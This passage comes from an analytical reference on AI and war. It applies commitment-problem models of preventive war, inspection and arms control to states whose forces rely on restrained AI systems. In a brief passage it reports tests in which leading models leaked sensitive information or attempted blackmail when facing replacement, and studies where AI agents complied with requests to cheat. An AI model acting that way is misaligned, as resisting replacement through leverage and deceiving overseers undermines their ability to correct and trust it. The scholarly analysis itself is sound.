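The 95 percent figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that A is trying to preserve the restraint. If A isn't, its engineers can build the last part without the model's help, or with help from a model that lacks the restraint.

B would therefore have to monitor the models A is developing as well as those in service. B would need to see each new model's training data and methods while A is still working on it, so A would be revealing these secrets to a state it may one day fight.

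### Inventions that have no disposition

Suppose A's AI refuses all weapons work but will do physics research. Over two years it designs a cheap and very sensitive magnetic sensor, which geologists use to look for ore. A's navy discovers that the sensor can also detect submarines. The navy fits several thousand of the sensors to buoys and can now track the submarines that B relies on to strike back after an attack. The buoys have no weights or dispositions for B to inspect, and they work just as well if A switches the AI off.

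Patell and Guest argue that a state could attack with technologies its AI helped invent, without using the AI again. To prevent this, the restraint would have to cover everything the AI might contribute to, including much research with both peaceful and military uses. They think this could be too great a sacrifice, because A would have to give up much of what it wanted the AI for, and B would probably have to do the same.

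A new device takes time to build, and several thousand buoys are hard to hide, but a new method can be much less conspicuous. If the AI finds a flaw in widely used software and reports it so that the makers can fix it, A's officers learn of a way into B's networks before B does, and they can use it without building anything.

An inspector looking for dangerous inventions would have to monitor a large part of A's science and industry, including its most secret programmes. In the United States, new weapons that come out of AI research might fall under Special Access Programs, which protect the most sensitive military technology. For some of these, the defence secretary can limit what Congress learns to the leaders of a few committees and a few of their staff, so a foreign inspector would need more access than most American legislators have.

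### Whether people are any different

This problem existed before AI, and Fearon's argument about broken promises was about states with human armies. A government that wants war has always been able to dismiss a cautious general and appoint a bolder one. B knew that A could replace its officers, and never assumed that their good character would bind A's future governments. But replacing people is slow and difficult in ways that have probably prevented some wars, and AI may remove part of that difficulty.

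A government that wants thousands of compliant officers has to win over or replace them one at a time, and each new officer takes years to train. When A retrains a model, it can copy the new weights to every machine that ran the old ones. Fitting an AI into a military can take months, as the American experience with Claude shows, but a retrained version of the same model would fit where the old one did, so A might avoid most of that work.

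Fewer people also need to know. Suppose each person who learns of a planned breach has a 1 percent chance of revealing it, independently of the others. If A needs 100 officers for the plan, the chance that at least one of them talks is

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63.

If a state needs five engineers to retrain a model, the chance of a leak is about 0.05. People's decisions to leak are not independent, because one leak encourages another and a government can pick loyal staff, but the gap is large enough to remain after a large correction for this.

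People may also refuse to help a state break a treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi observe that treaties often forbid things that many of a state's own employees would rather not do anyway. Those who help may face foreign sanctions or an international court, or lose their careers when domestic politics change. These risks would not deter an AI trained only to be loyal, and it would be less likely to alert the press. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite some experimental support for this. In the studies, people cheated more when they delegated a task to an AI, and AI agents went along with requests to cheat far more often than human agents did.

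These arguments concern AI that nobody has trained to respect the law. Today's systems do sometimes refuse, as Claude did at one American agency. Maas and Olasunkanmi also describe tests in which leading models leaked sensitive information or attempted blackmail when they faced replacement by a newer version. A government would be unwise to count on their silent obedience. But A can treat refusals and leaks as faults and try to train them away, whereas it has no comparably quick way to remove its officers' scruples. Those scruples are not reliable either. Soldiers have committed atrocities with and without orders, and whole institutions have gone along with breaches of the law.

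All five routes also depend on people. Someone has to retrain the model, falsify the radar data or lay the buoys, and any of these people might refuse or warn B. This check weakens as A needs fewer people for the work. B's engineers could find that A's AI has an excellent disposition in the same year that A hands it more staff work and research, and so becomes able to start a war with the help of far fewer people.

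## Why a coming shift in power can cause war with nothing hidden

B's ministers now know everything about A's AI and the intentions of the people who command it. They also know that A is growing stronger, and in Fearon's model of preventive war, that knowledge can be enough to make them attack.

### The model

The earlier examples divided a good once. Suppose instead that A and B divide it again every year. The good is worth 1 each year, and both states care a little less about later years than about the present. Each values next year's share at *d* times this year's, the following year's at *d*², and so on, where *d* lies between 0 and 1. Holding the whole good for ever is then worth

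1 + *d* + *d*² + … = 1/(1 − *d*),

which comes to 10 if *d* is 0.9.

Each year A announces the share of the good it will take, and B either accepts the rest or goes to war. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole good from then on. A would win with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> this year and with a higher probability *p*<sub>2</sub> from next year on. B loses a one-time amount *c* if there is a war. Both states know all of these numbers.

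B's choice this year depends on what it expects next year, when war will be worth (1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/(1 − *d*) − *c* to B. A will then take the most it can without leaving B worse off than fighting, which is *p*<sub>2</sub> + *c*(1 − *d*) every year from then on. The total left for B will be worth exactly as much as war. A might promise this year to take less, but next year it will have no reason to keep the promise.

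War this year is worth (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − *d*) − *c* to B. The most A can do to buy peace is to give B the whole good this year, and after that B gets the poor terms just described. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + *d*[(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/(1 − *d*) − *c*].

B attacks if war is worth more than this. Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) and cancelling gives

*d* × *p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > (1 − *d*)² × *c*.

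If *d* = 0.9, *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.4 and *c* = 1, fighting reduces B's payoff by a tenth of the total at stake, as in the earlier examples. War now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to B. If A's chance of winning will rise to 0.8 next year, A will then take 0.9 a year and leave B 0.1, worth 1 in total. Even if B gets everything this year, peace is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so B attacks. If A's chance will rise only to 0.45, B can expect 4.5 from next year onwards. Peace is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05, so B stays at peace. The tipping point is a little under 0.46.

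The formula holds only while a later war would still be worth something to B. In this example, it stops holding once *p*<sub>2</sub> passes 0.9, even though A could still lose. Beyond that point, B would accept any terms rather than fight, so A could take everything, and peace would be worth at most the one good year to B.

The war leaves both sides worse off than a treaty they both kept. Suppose A also loses 1 by fighting, so that fighting now is worth 3 to A. A treaty giving B 0.6 every year would be worth 6 to B and 4 to A, so each would gain 1 over fighting if both kept it. Both governments can see this, but they can also see that from next year A would do better by taking 0.9.

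### The peace that B fears

In this model, A never attacks. It takes a larger share and leaves B to choose between accepting this and fighting. As Fearon stresses, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later. The engineers' finding that A's AI would not start an attack on B is therefore less reassuring than it seemed. Such an AI could still help A's navy occupy a disputed stretch of sea and defend the ships if B fired on them. To protect B's share, the AI would have to refuse to press an advantage at all, which is much harder to define than refusing to attack, and harder to test for.

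Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to press Washington for concessions for years, even though it would not have invaded the United States. On his account, the war was meant to keep Iraq from gaining that leverage.

B also has a commitment problem. If B could bind itself now to fight next year for its old share, A would gain nothing from its new strength, and B would have no reason to attack early. But A knows that fighting for that share next year will be a bad choice for B.

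In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, but it could have pressed harder in the Balkans, and Austria would have had to give way. Russia might have wanted to promise moderation to avoid an attack, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so clearly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. The fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, though Fearon doesn't claim that it caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. The historian A. J. P. Taylor went further, arguing that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

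A rising state that sees the danger of war has a reason to give away some of its new strength. Fearon sees this motive in the old European custom of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. State A could likewise slow its own military AI, since states choose to create some power shifts.

### How large and how fast the shift must be

In Fearon's game A makes all the demands, so next year it keeps everything that the two states save by not fighting. B would still choose war if A gave up those savings, as Powell shows by considering the most that A could credibly promise. A will never accept less than it could get by fighting, but it might leave B all the rest. With *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.8, war next year will be worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 to A, which leaves 3 for B. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to B, which is less than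 the 5 it can expect from war.

Powell's general condition compares two quantities. Let *M*<sub>A</sub> and *M*<sub>B</sub> be what A and B could each secure by fighting this year, and *M*<sub>A</sub>′ what A could secure by fighting next year. Bargaining breaks down if

*d* × *M*<sub>A</sub>′ − *M*<sub>A</sub> > 1/(1 − *d*) − (*M*<sub>A</sub> + *M*<sub>B</sub>).

The left side is the growth in A's power from one year to the next. The right side is what peace saves, which is the total to be divided minus what the two states could secure by force. In the example the left side is 0.9 × 7 − 3 = 3.3 and the right side is 10 − (3 + 5) = 2, so there is war. With *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.45 the left side falls to 0.15 and peace is possible. When A can promise this generously, B attacks only if A's chance of winning reaches about 0.66, compared with 0.46 when A keeps all the savings.

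Whether a shift in power causes war depends on its speed as much as its size. In the harsher game, where A makes all the demands, B never attacks if A's chance of winning climbs from 0.4 to 0.8 in eight yearly steps of 0.05. A leaves B 0.95 of the good in the first year, 0.9 in the second, and so on down to 0.6 in the eighth, after which B gets 0.1 every year. B ends up exactly as weak as it would have been after a sudden shift, but A has compensated it along the way. If the whole climb happens in one year, A has only that year to compensate B, and even giving B the entire good is not enough to prevent an attack.

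A "year" here just means the time between one bargain and the next. A shift counts as fast if a lot of power moves before B can next collect a payment or fight.

The result also depends on how one counts the damage of war. A one-time cost of 1 is small compared with an endless stream of benefits, especially if the states are patient. Powell finds it more natural to assume that war permanently destroys some fraction *k* of the good. If the states are very patient, B then attacks when the rise in A's chance of winning, multiplied by (1 − *k*), is greater than *k*. For example, if war destroys a fifth of the good, A's chance of winning must rise by more than 0.25 for B to attack. Under this assumption, small shifts in power don't cause war.

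Powell found the same mechanism in the other two situations that Fearon had described. A state that bargains when it could have struck first gives its rival the chance to strike, which amounts to a sudden shift in the rival's favour. In bargaining over territory, if each small piece of land changes the chance of winning a war only slightly, A can take a little more each year and always leave B just willing to accept. War occurs only if a concession changes that chance sharply, as when a mountain pass changes hands. If war destroys a fifth of the good, the jump must again be about 0.25.

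Powell describes a separate mechanism, the expense of deterrence, that can cause war with nothing hidden even when the balance of power isn't shifting. Suppose two equal states each hold half the good and must each spend 0.15 a year on arms to stop the other attacking. Peace gives each state 0.35 a year, worth 3.5 in all. A war at even odds that costs each state 1 is worth 4 to each, because the winner no longer has to arm against a rival. Both would prefer to disarm, but neither can trust the other to stay disarmed. Two states that expected to spend heavily on military AI for decades might be in this position.

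### A verified AI in the model

The calculation so far does not include A's AI. The following extension is an illustration made for this reference and does not come from Fearon or Powell.

Suppose a treaty gives B 0.6 a year, starting this year. B's engineers have established beyond doubt that A's present AI would hold A to those terms even after the power shift, and that A's forces cannot act without it. Let *q* be the chance that this restraint still governs A's conduct once the shift has happened. If it does, B gets 0.6 a year for good, worth 6. If it doesn't, A takes 0.9 a year and B's remainder is worth 1. With *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.8 as before, peace is worth

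0.6 + 0.9 × [6*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*)] = 1.5 + 4.5*q*

to B. War is worth 5, so B stays at peace only if *q* is at least about 0.78. If A sweetened the treaty by giving B the whole good in the first year, the threshold would fall to about 0.69.

An inspection affects *q* by showing B whether the restraint exists today. Suppose B is 95 percent sure that it does and thinks it has an 80 percent chance of lasting. Then *q* is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is just too low to keep B from attacking. A perfect inspection that confirmed the restraint would raise *q* to 0.8 and prevent the war. But if the restraint has only a 70 percent chance of lasting, even a perfect inspection cannot raise *q* above 0.7, and only making the restraint more likely to last could.

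The example favors inspection by assuming that the restraint has to survive only once. But A will keep updating its AI for as long as the treaty lasts. Suppose the restraint might fail in any year, and that once it has failed, A takes 0.9 a year from then on. B then prefers peace only if the yearly chance of failure is below about 2.8 percent. If A made one new version a year, and the restraint had a 95 percent chance of surviving each one, the yearly chance of failure would be 5 percent. Peace would then be worth about 4.4 to B, and B would attack.

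B's choice also depends on the terms of the restraint. If the restraint secured B only 0.5 a year, peace would be worth exactly 5 even if B were certain the restraint would last forever, so B would gain nothing by choosing peace over war.

These thresholds come from invented numbers, and a more damaging war would lower them. If B's losses from war were 2 instead of 1, and the later division stayed the same, *q* would need to be only about 0.56. A firmer result is that B's decision depends on a probability that can't be measured by examining today's weights, because it reflects what A's government will do with those weights.

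### Whether a restrained state only needs to be known

One objection is that a truly restrained A has no commitment problem, because it will keep the treaty willingly. If B still fears A, B has misjudged A, and better information would correct the mistake.

The objection is correct if A would rather honour the treaty than dominate B, even when it could dominate B at no risk, and if that preference will last. B then only needs to find this out. But people often call a state restrained because of how it behaves, and the same aims can produce different behaviour as power changes. Suppose A wants as large a share as it can get without a war. This year that means offering B generous terms, and next year, when A is stronger, it means taking 0.9. An inspector who read its ministers' minds in both years would find the same aims and the same sincere wish for peace. B attacks because it understands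 those aims perfectly and can foresee what A will demand next year.

A's aims may also change, so even if B knows exactly what A's ministers want today, it can only estimate what they or their successors will want later.

Patell and Guest call a change in a state's power the power-shift problem and a change in its aims the type-shift problem. Growing power can make a deterrent worthless, because a sum of money that would deter a state today may seem trivial after AI has made it enormously rich. Changes in aims are hard to predict because no official has ever held the kind of power AI could bring. An official's record of restraint is weak evidence of how they would use that power, and a rival may assume the worst.

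In an appendix, Patell and Guest quantify the second problem by measuring B's losses against a peace in which A keeps its word. Suppose B loses *c* if there is a war and *V*<sub>B</sub> if A turns aggressive after the shift. B stays at peace only if the chance that A will turn aggressive is at most *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>. In the illustration above, a kept treaty is worth 6 to B, war 5 and a broken treaty 1.5, so *c* is 1 and *V*<sub>B</sub> is 4.5. B will therefore tolerate a chance of up to about 22 percent, which is equivalent to requiring a *q* of at least 0.78.

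The two problems affect an AI and its owner differently. A disposition covers situations the AI has never faced, so a perfect inspection would reveal how A's AI would behave if A were dominant. If engineers found that the model would keep treaties only while A was weak, they would know not to trust it. In that sense, inspection could solve the power-shift problem for the AI itself, but not for the government that owns it, because the government has more reason to retrain or replace the model as A grows stronger. Whenever the government does so, the effect on B is much like a change of type.

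### Why an aggressive state would act restrained

A might try to show B that it is trustworthy by doing something expensive. Patell and Guest adapted one of Fearon's later models to see whether this could work. In their model, A is either restrained, and gains nothing from dominating B, or aggressive, and only A knows which. A first chooses a costly signal. B sees it and decides whether to start a preventive war. If B holds back, A acquires a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it against B.

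Suppose the signal is a sunk cost, money that A spends whatever happens later. In the running example, keeping the treaty is worth 1 more than war to either kind of A, so a restrained A would pay up to 1 to avoid being attacked. An aggressive A would gain that 1 and would also go on to take 0.9 a year instead of the 0.4 the treaty allows. The extra is worth 4.5 today, so it would pay up to 5.5. An aggressive A would therefore copy any gesture that a restrained A was willing to pay for. If the gesture cost 3, only an aggressive A would make it, so seeing it should alarm B.

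A coming shift in power reverses the usual logic of costly signals. A government that mobilises its army in a crisis shows that it is willing to fight, because a government that did not care about the dispute would not bear the expense. But when a decisive advantage is coming, the state with bad intentions has the most to gain from being left alone, so it will give up the most to look harmless. Signals whose costs A will have to bear later, whatever it does, fail for the same reason.

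Suppose A faces a penalty only if it breaks the treaty. If the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination, even an aggressive A gains nothing by breaking the treaty, so B doesn't need to know whether A is aggressive. Patell and Guest find that peace without this knowledge is possible if, and only if, the penalty is at least that large. With a smaller penalty, an aggressive A would agree to the terms, wait until it had the advantage, then break the treaty and incur the penalty.

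The penalty for breaking a promise may have to be very large to deter a state, because the gain may be enormous. A public promise puts a government's reputation at risk, but voters may not punish leaders for breaking a promise to an enemy if the voters profit from it, and other states may have little chance to punish a country that has outgrown them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since even a dominant state might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt it would be enough by itself. Whether states could raise the penalty far enough by other means, such as pledging assets they would forfeit, is a separate question.

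They found one case in which a signal separates the two kinds of state. An aggressive A might be so afraid that B, if left alone, will build its own powerful AI that it would rather fight now than let its advantage go unused. Such a state would refuse a large enough penalty, and its refusal would reveal that it is aggressive. The penalty would have to exceed the gain from domination by at least the cost of a war. A treaty that depended on this signal would expose an aggressive A only if A also had this fear.

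The penalty is harder to set if A's type can change. A penalty that deters A's current government may be too small to deter a later one that values domination more, so A would have to accept a penalty large enough to restrain successors it cannot predict.

### Whether AI would shift power this much

Whether AI creates this danger depends on how far and how fast it would shift the odds. Delaney expects that the only country with superintelligence would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, and thinks this makes the commitment problem unusually severe. In the model, *p*<sub>2</sub> rises to nearly 1, so B can't count on getting anything after this year.

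The case for a sudden shift rests on AI that speeds up its own development. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who hold this view believe that beyond some point a leader could keep its advantage indefinitely. One of them, the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. More than half of those who answered saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of machines outperforming people at most tasks. The paper also notes the sceptics' reply that good ideas still have to go through procurement, production and adoption, which limits how fast an economy can speed up. If similar delays spread A's military gains over ten years, B may face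 a gradual shift, during which A can keep the peace by making concessions along the way.

Openness about the race would not remove the danger of a fast shift in power. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest risk is a long, murky period before very powerful AI arrives, when states may misjudge each other, and that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. She may well be right about these information problems, but in Powell's model both states see everything, and the speed of the shift causes the war.

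Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike on a nuclear power concern the damage war would do as well as the odds of success. Suppose A is about to gain a decisive advantage, so that B can expect at most one good year, worth 1, from peace. Suppose also that fighting now is worth 6 to B before subtracting the damage it would suffer. If that damage is 4, fighting is worth 6 − 4 = 2 and B attacks. If it is 6, fighting is worth nothing and B prefers its one good year. B might therefore hold back if it expects nuclear retaliation, even if it is certain that A will later subjugate it. Fearon also expects that B's own missiles would still work after A's rise, in which case A could not safely take everything. Patell and Guest are less sure that fear of nuclear war would hold B back, since a government that believes its country's survival is at stake might accept the risk.

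An advantage might also be real but short. Rendall and colleagues report the view that espionage would soon let rivals catch up. Suppose A's dominance leaves B with nothing for a while before B recovers and again gets 0.6 a year. If B gets nothing for one year, peace is still worth about 5.5 to it, more than the 5 it gets from war. If that lasts two years, peace is worth only about 4.97, so B attacks. To keep the peace, B would therefore need to expect a quick recovery and believe that A would not use its dominance to make recovery impossible. But as Patell and Guest point out, A's restraint would need to last only until B caught up.

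The doubts that Patell and Guest describe may do more to prevent war than any of this. B may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether A is on course to get one, and whether A would use it against B. Suppose B gets nothing after this year if all three are true, and keeps its 0.6 a year if not. B then attacks if it puts the chance of all three above about 19 percent. If it thinks each is 55 percent likely, given the ones before it, the combined chance is about 17 percent and it stays at peace. At 60 percent each, the chance is about 22 percent and it attacks. When B is this close to the threshold, modest reassurance on any one point could prevent a war.

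Estimates of the chance of a decisive advantage fall on both sides of that line. If B thought the chance was 10 percent, it would stay at peace even if it were sure A would exploit the advantage. If B thought the chance was 50 percent, it would need to be about 63 percent confident that A's restraint would last in order to stay at peace. That is lower than the 78 percent in the earlier illustration, where the shift was certain, but peace would still depend on B's confidence in A's future conduct.

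B acts on its own estimate of these chances, which may be wrong. AI is harder to count than missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out. Inspection could correct an exaggerated fear by showing that A's systems are weaker than B supposed, but it could also show that they are stronger. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that the United States would be in danger if states raced to build very powerful AI because they expected the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting lead. They propose making the AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it would achieve less. In the model, this lowers what B can gain by fighting now. It does not improve the peace that B would face afterwards, so a B that gave up its attack for this reason would still expect to lose most of its share.

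## Whether repeated inspection can deter a broken promise

A single inspection does not bind A, but B's engineers could return every month for as long as the treaty lasts, and B could threaten to punish A if they ever found that A had retrained its AI or begun a secret build-up. B would only have to make sure that A never gained by cheating, without having to trust A's ministers or guess what their successors will want. This is probably the best reply to the argument so far, since it grants that A may one day want to break its promise.

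### What cheating is worth

Suppose keeping the treaty is worth 3 to A in every period, whether a period is a month or a year. If A cheats, it gets 5 a period until B catches it and responds, and 1 a period from then on, because B takes back its concessions and arms against A. As before, A values each period at 0.9 times the one before it. Keeping the treaty for ever is then worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. If B needs *L* periods to catch A and respond, cheating is worth

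5 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*L*</sup>)/0.1 + 1 × 0.9<sup>*L*</sup>/0.1 = 50 − 40 × 0.9<sup>*L*</sup>.

This comes to about 28.7 with a lag of six periods, so A keeps its promise, but a lag of seven raises it to about 30.9, and A cheats.

Inspection can also deter A even if the engineers don't catch it on a fixed schedule. If they have the same chance of catching A in each period, and B responds at once, any chance above one in nine is enough. Repeated inspections can therefore deter A even if each one often misses the violation.

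Now suppose that cheating makes A so strong that B can no longer punish it properly, and A still gets 4 a period after being caught. Cheating is then worth at least 40 to A even if B finds out immediately, so no detection lag is short enough to deter it. The same was true in the example of preventive war, where B had nothing to gain from fighting once A had grown stronger.

B therefore has to act before A reaches that point. Breakout time is the time a state needs, after it starts to break an agreement, to gain an advantage that others cannot reverse. Repeated inspection can deter A only if

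time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.

If A could break out in four periods, a lag of five would be too long, even though the payoffs alone would allow six. Negotiators reasoned this way about Iran's nuclear programme before the 2015 agreement.

### Build-ups that a state chooses

In the model of preventive war, A's power grew on its own, and B could only decide whether to fight before that happened. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to invest in its military. They find that if rivals can see that decision perfectly, peace prevails, because the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing.

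Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that A could start a build-up that would raise its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.8 next year. If B sees A start, it will attack, because war is worth 5 to B and waiting is worth at most 1.9. War is worth only 3 to A, while a treaty that gives A 0.4 of the good each year is worth 4, so A does not start. B's readiness to fight led to war when the shift was coming anyway, but here it makes B's threat believable enough to prevent both the build-up and the war.

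The result is different if B can't see what A is doing. Suppose the build-up costs A 0.9. If A builds in secret and B holds back, A gets 8.5 before that cost, and B gets 1.5 instead of the 6 it would get from a kept treaty. If B were sure that A was keeping the treaty, it would hold back, and A would then do better to build. But if B were sure that A was building, it would attack, and A would have wasted its money. In the only stable outcome, each side acts unpredictably. With these numbers, A builds two times in nine, and B attacks four times in five. A was keeping the treaty in seven out of nine of those attacks.

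Debs and Monteiro describe this danger in general terms. A state may be tempted to present its rivals with a finished build-up, and rivals who know this may strike without conclusive evidence. On their account, a commitment problem over a chosen build-up leads to war only if the build-up might go unseen, so inspection can help much more than the last section suggested. To deter A from starting a build-up in the example, B's engineers would need about a 65 percent chance of catching it before it worsened B's odds in a war. B could then safely hold back unless the engineers reported something.

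But the threat deters only large steps. If a build-up would raise A's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.45, B would rather stay at peace than fight over it, so A could proceed even with B watching.

### Ships, aircraft and data centres

How far this helps with AI depends on which shifts in power a government chooses and which of those its rivals can see. B can see A build a large data centre for military use, but may not see A retrain a model. A's government hardly chooses other changes, such as when its companies find better ways to train models, chips get cheaper, researchers publish, and its army grows stronger because the whole economy has. B could threaten war unless A held its companies back, which would make their progress something A had chosen to allow. But A would then have to give up civilian gains as well as military ones, and B would have to be willing to fight over a rival's economic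 growth.

The arms control treaties of the 1920s and 1930s show how much visibility matters. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them without inspectors. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made airliners could soon switch to bombers, and foreign governments could not tell the two industries apart.

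B could probably count A's data centres because, like battleships, they are large and slow to build. But like aircraft factories, they have both civilian and military uses. The same chips can serve a bank in the morning and an air force in the afternoon, so B would need much closer access to learn what A was running on them.

Some rough figures show how differently the timing condition applies to building a data centre and retraining a model. Suppose A needs 18 months to build a new military data centre, B notices the construction after three months, and B needs another six to respond. B has nine months to spare. Now suppose A retrains a model in a week. If B's engineers visit every three months, A may have been using the new model for most of that time before they find out. Sensors that checked the weights continuously might alert B the same day, but B would still need six months to respond,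 and A would have the new model long before then.

How quickly A can break out depends on its military forces as well as on how fast it can retrain its AI. If A's drones and missiles could already defeat B, and only the AI's reluctance to strike first holds them back, A can break out about as fast as its engineers can retrain the model. If A also has to build several thousand more drones, B has until the drones are ready to respond. Replacing the model with another can take months, as the Pentagon found when it gave up Claude, but only if A hasn't prepared the replacement in advance. So B has the least time to respond under a treaty that leaves A's forces in place and relies on the good behaviour of its AI.

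### After detection

Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", that even very good inspection would not deter a state that thought it could discourage, circumvent or absorb the reaction to a violation. His earlier study for the RAND Corporation, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), described four kinds of possible consequences. World opinion might turn against the violator, the injured country might respond politically, it might restore the military situation that would have existed without the agreement, or it might go further than that.

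Iklé expected little from the first two, for reasons that Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*. The public soon forgets, and the injured government may not want to risk its long-term policies over a violation that has already succeeded. Sanctions would worry a cautious violator more than an adventurous one.

Restoring the old military situation is not enough to deter cheating either. Iklé summed up the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A violator gains if its cheating goes undetected, and if it is caught, it is back where it would have been without a treaty.

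The repeated game suggests that he was slightly too pessimistic, because losing a treaty is itself a punishment if the treaty was worth something. Suppose A would get 2.5 a period without a treaty and 3 with one. If B responds to a breach only by arming as before, the promise still holds, but only if the detection lag is at most two periods, instead of six. If B can push A's payoff down to 0, the lag can be as long as eight. If A would do just as well without a treaty, B's return to arming doesn't deter a breach, because A keeps whatever it gained before B caught it.

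If B learns that A has removed its model's restraints, B can restore the balance within days by removing its own model's restraints, but this doesn't punish A. Iklé thought real punishment required the injured side to be visibly ready to spend more on defence and to risk a faster arms race. B's threat to punish A is itself a promise, which B may be unwilling to keep when the time comes, and A may count on that.

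B would probably also want help from other countries, but they might not trust its evidence. Roberts describes how the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and many friendly governments concluded that American evidence could not be trusted. B's evidence would be harder to explain than the American evidence, since A could call any change in its weights a routine update.

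Countries not threatened by a violation also have little reason to punish it. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern members of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty did little about North Korea's violations, and that East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. If A were seeking power over everybody, B might find allies more easily, but B would still have to convince them before A broke out.

### Threats to sabotage a rival's project

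B could save time by preparing its response in advance. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence built on this idea. States would watch each other's leading AI projects and disable any that looked like a bid for dominance, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by missile. The plan also includes communication between the rivals and building data centres in rural areas, where a strike would not kill civilians, according to AI Frontiers' critique, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

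If B had its tools ready, the response might take days instead of months. B would also not need to know whether A's AI was well behaved, because the threat applies to any project powerful enough to be dangerous. This avoids most of the difficulties of verifying dispositions.

However, sabotage is mainly restoration in Iklé's sense. A loses the project and the money it spent, but can then start again. In the example where the build-up costs 0.9, suppose B responds by wrecking the project instead of going to war, and otherwise keeps to the treaty. A successful build-up is worth 4.5 more to A than the treaty, so A will try whenever it has more than a one-in-five chance of escaping sabotage. B would have to stop over 80 percent of attempts, compared with 65 percent when it threatened war. But B is more likely to carry out a threat of sabotage, because sabotage would harm B less than war would.

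B also has to know when to strike, and AI Frontiers doubts that it would. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but progress may come from better algorithms, which satellites can't detect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less infrastructure than leading American models, and senior officials in two US administrations said they were surprised. Development is also spread across many companies and sites. And if progress came in sudden jumps, as some people expect, a project might go from harmless to unstoppable before the rival's analysts agreed on what they had seen.

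The opposite mistake is as dangerous. AI Frontiers imagines China buying large numbers of advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and Washington taking this for a race to superintelligence. Even good intelligence could produce many such errors if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose 2 percent of the projects that B watches are real bids, and B's analysts raise an alarm over 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. Then only

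0.018/(0.018 + 0.049) ≈ 27 percent

of their alarms are about real bids, and nearly three strikes out of four would hit a harmless project. B could wait for more evidence, but waiting uses up the time that the whole plan was meant to save. A, for its part, might strike first if it feared a mistaken attack.

AI Frontiers proposes that states monitor more things, including algorithms, and agree on clear thresholds for action. That seems sensible, but B can't monitor A's algorithms from outside, and an inspector or spy who understands them well enough to judge A's progress could also help B copy them.

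### When inspection endangers the state that allows it

The argument so far has assumed that B's engineers can study A's AI without A losing any secrets. Coe and Vaynman think arms control is so rare mainly because this assumption fails. They first consider the case where it holds. If inspection reveals cheating and nothing else of military value, they find that some treaty is always possible, even when the inspected state could arm quickly and its rival could respond only slowly.

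This is consistent with the earlier example, in which no lag was short enough, because the treaty there gave A only 3 a period and A still got 4 after B caught it. Coe and Vaynman argue that with perfect inspection, cheating gets A no more than it could have had by arming openly with no treaty. A treaty saves both states the cost of arming and of responding, so there must be terms that both prefer to no treaty. If the treaty gave A 4.2 a period instead of 3, the promise would hold with a lag of up to two periods.

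The result has limits that matter for AI. It concerns build-ups that a state chooses, so it doesn't help with ordinary progress. Coe and Vaynman also assume that a build-up makes only modest headway in any one period, which usually gives the other side a chance to react. A retrained model could be in service before B could respond to an alarm. Their inspectors sometimes miss cheating but never raise a false alarm, and B could not count on avoiding false alarms when inspecting an AI.

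Because inspection usually reveals more than cheating, the inspectors must see enough to deter A from cheating, but not so much that B would do better to attack. In the running example, the treaty is worth 6 to B and war is worth 5, because B would win with probability 0.6. Suppose the inspectors also learn where A's command posts are and how A defends them. If this raises B's chance of winning above 0.7, war is worth more than 6 to B, and B will break the treaty and attack. If B needs that much access to catch A's cheating, the two states can't agree on these terms. A could offer B a larger share to keep B from attacking, but A would then have less to lose by cheating.

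Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see inside them, but he also lived there. The office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also handled his personal safety. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed its people in earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive visits, and American officials concluded that it still had weapons to hide, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996.

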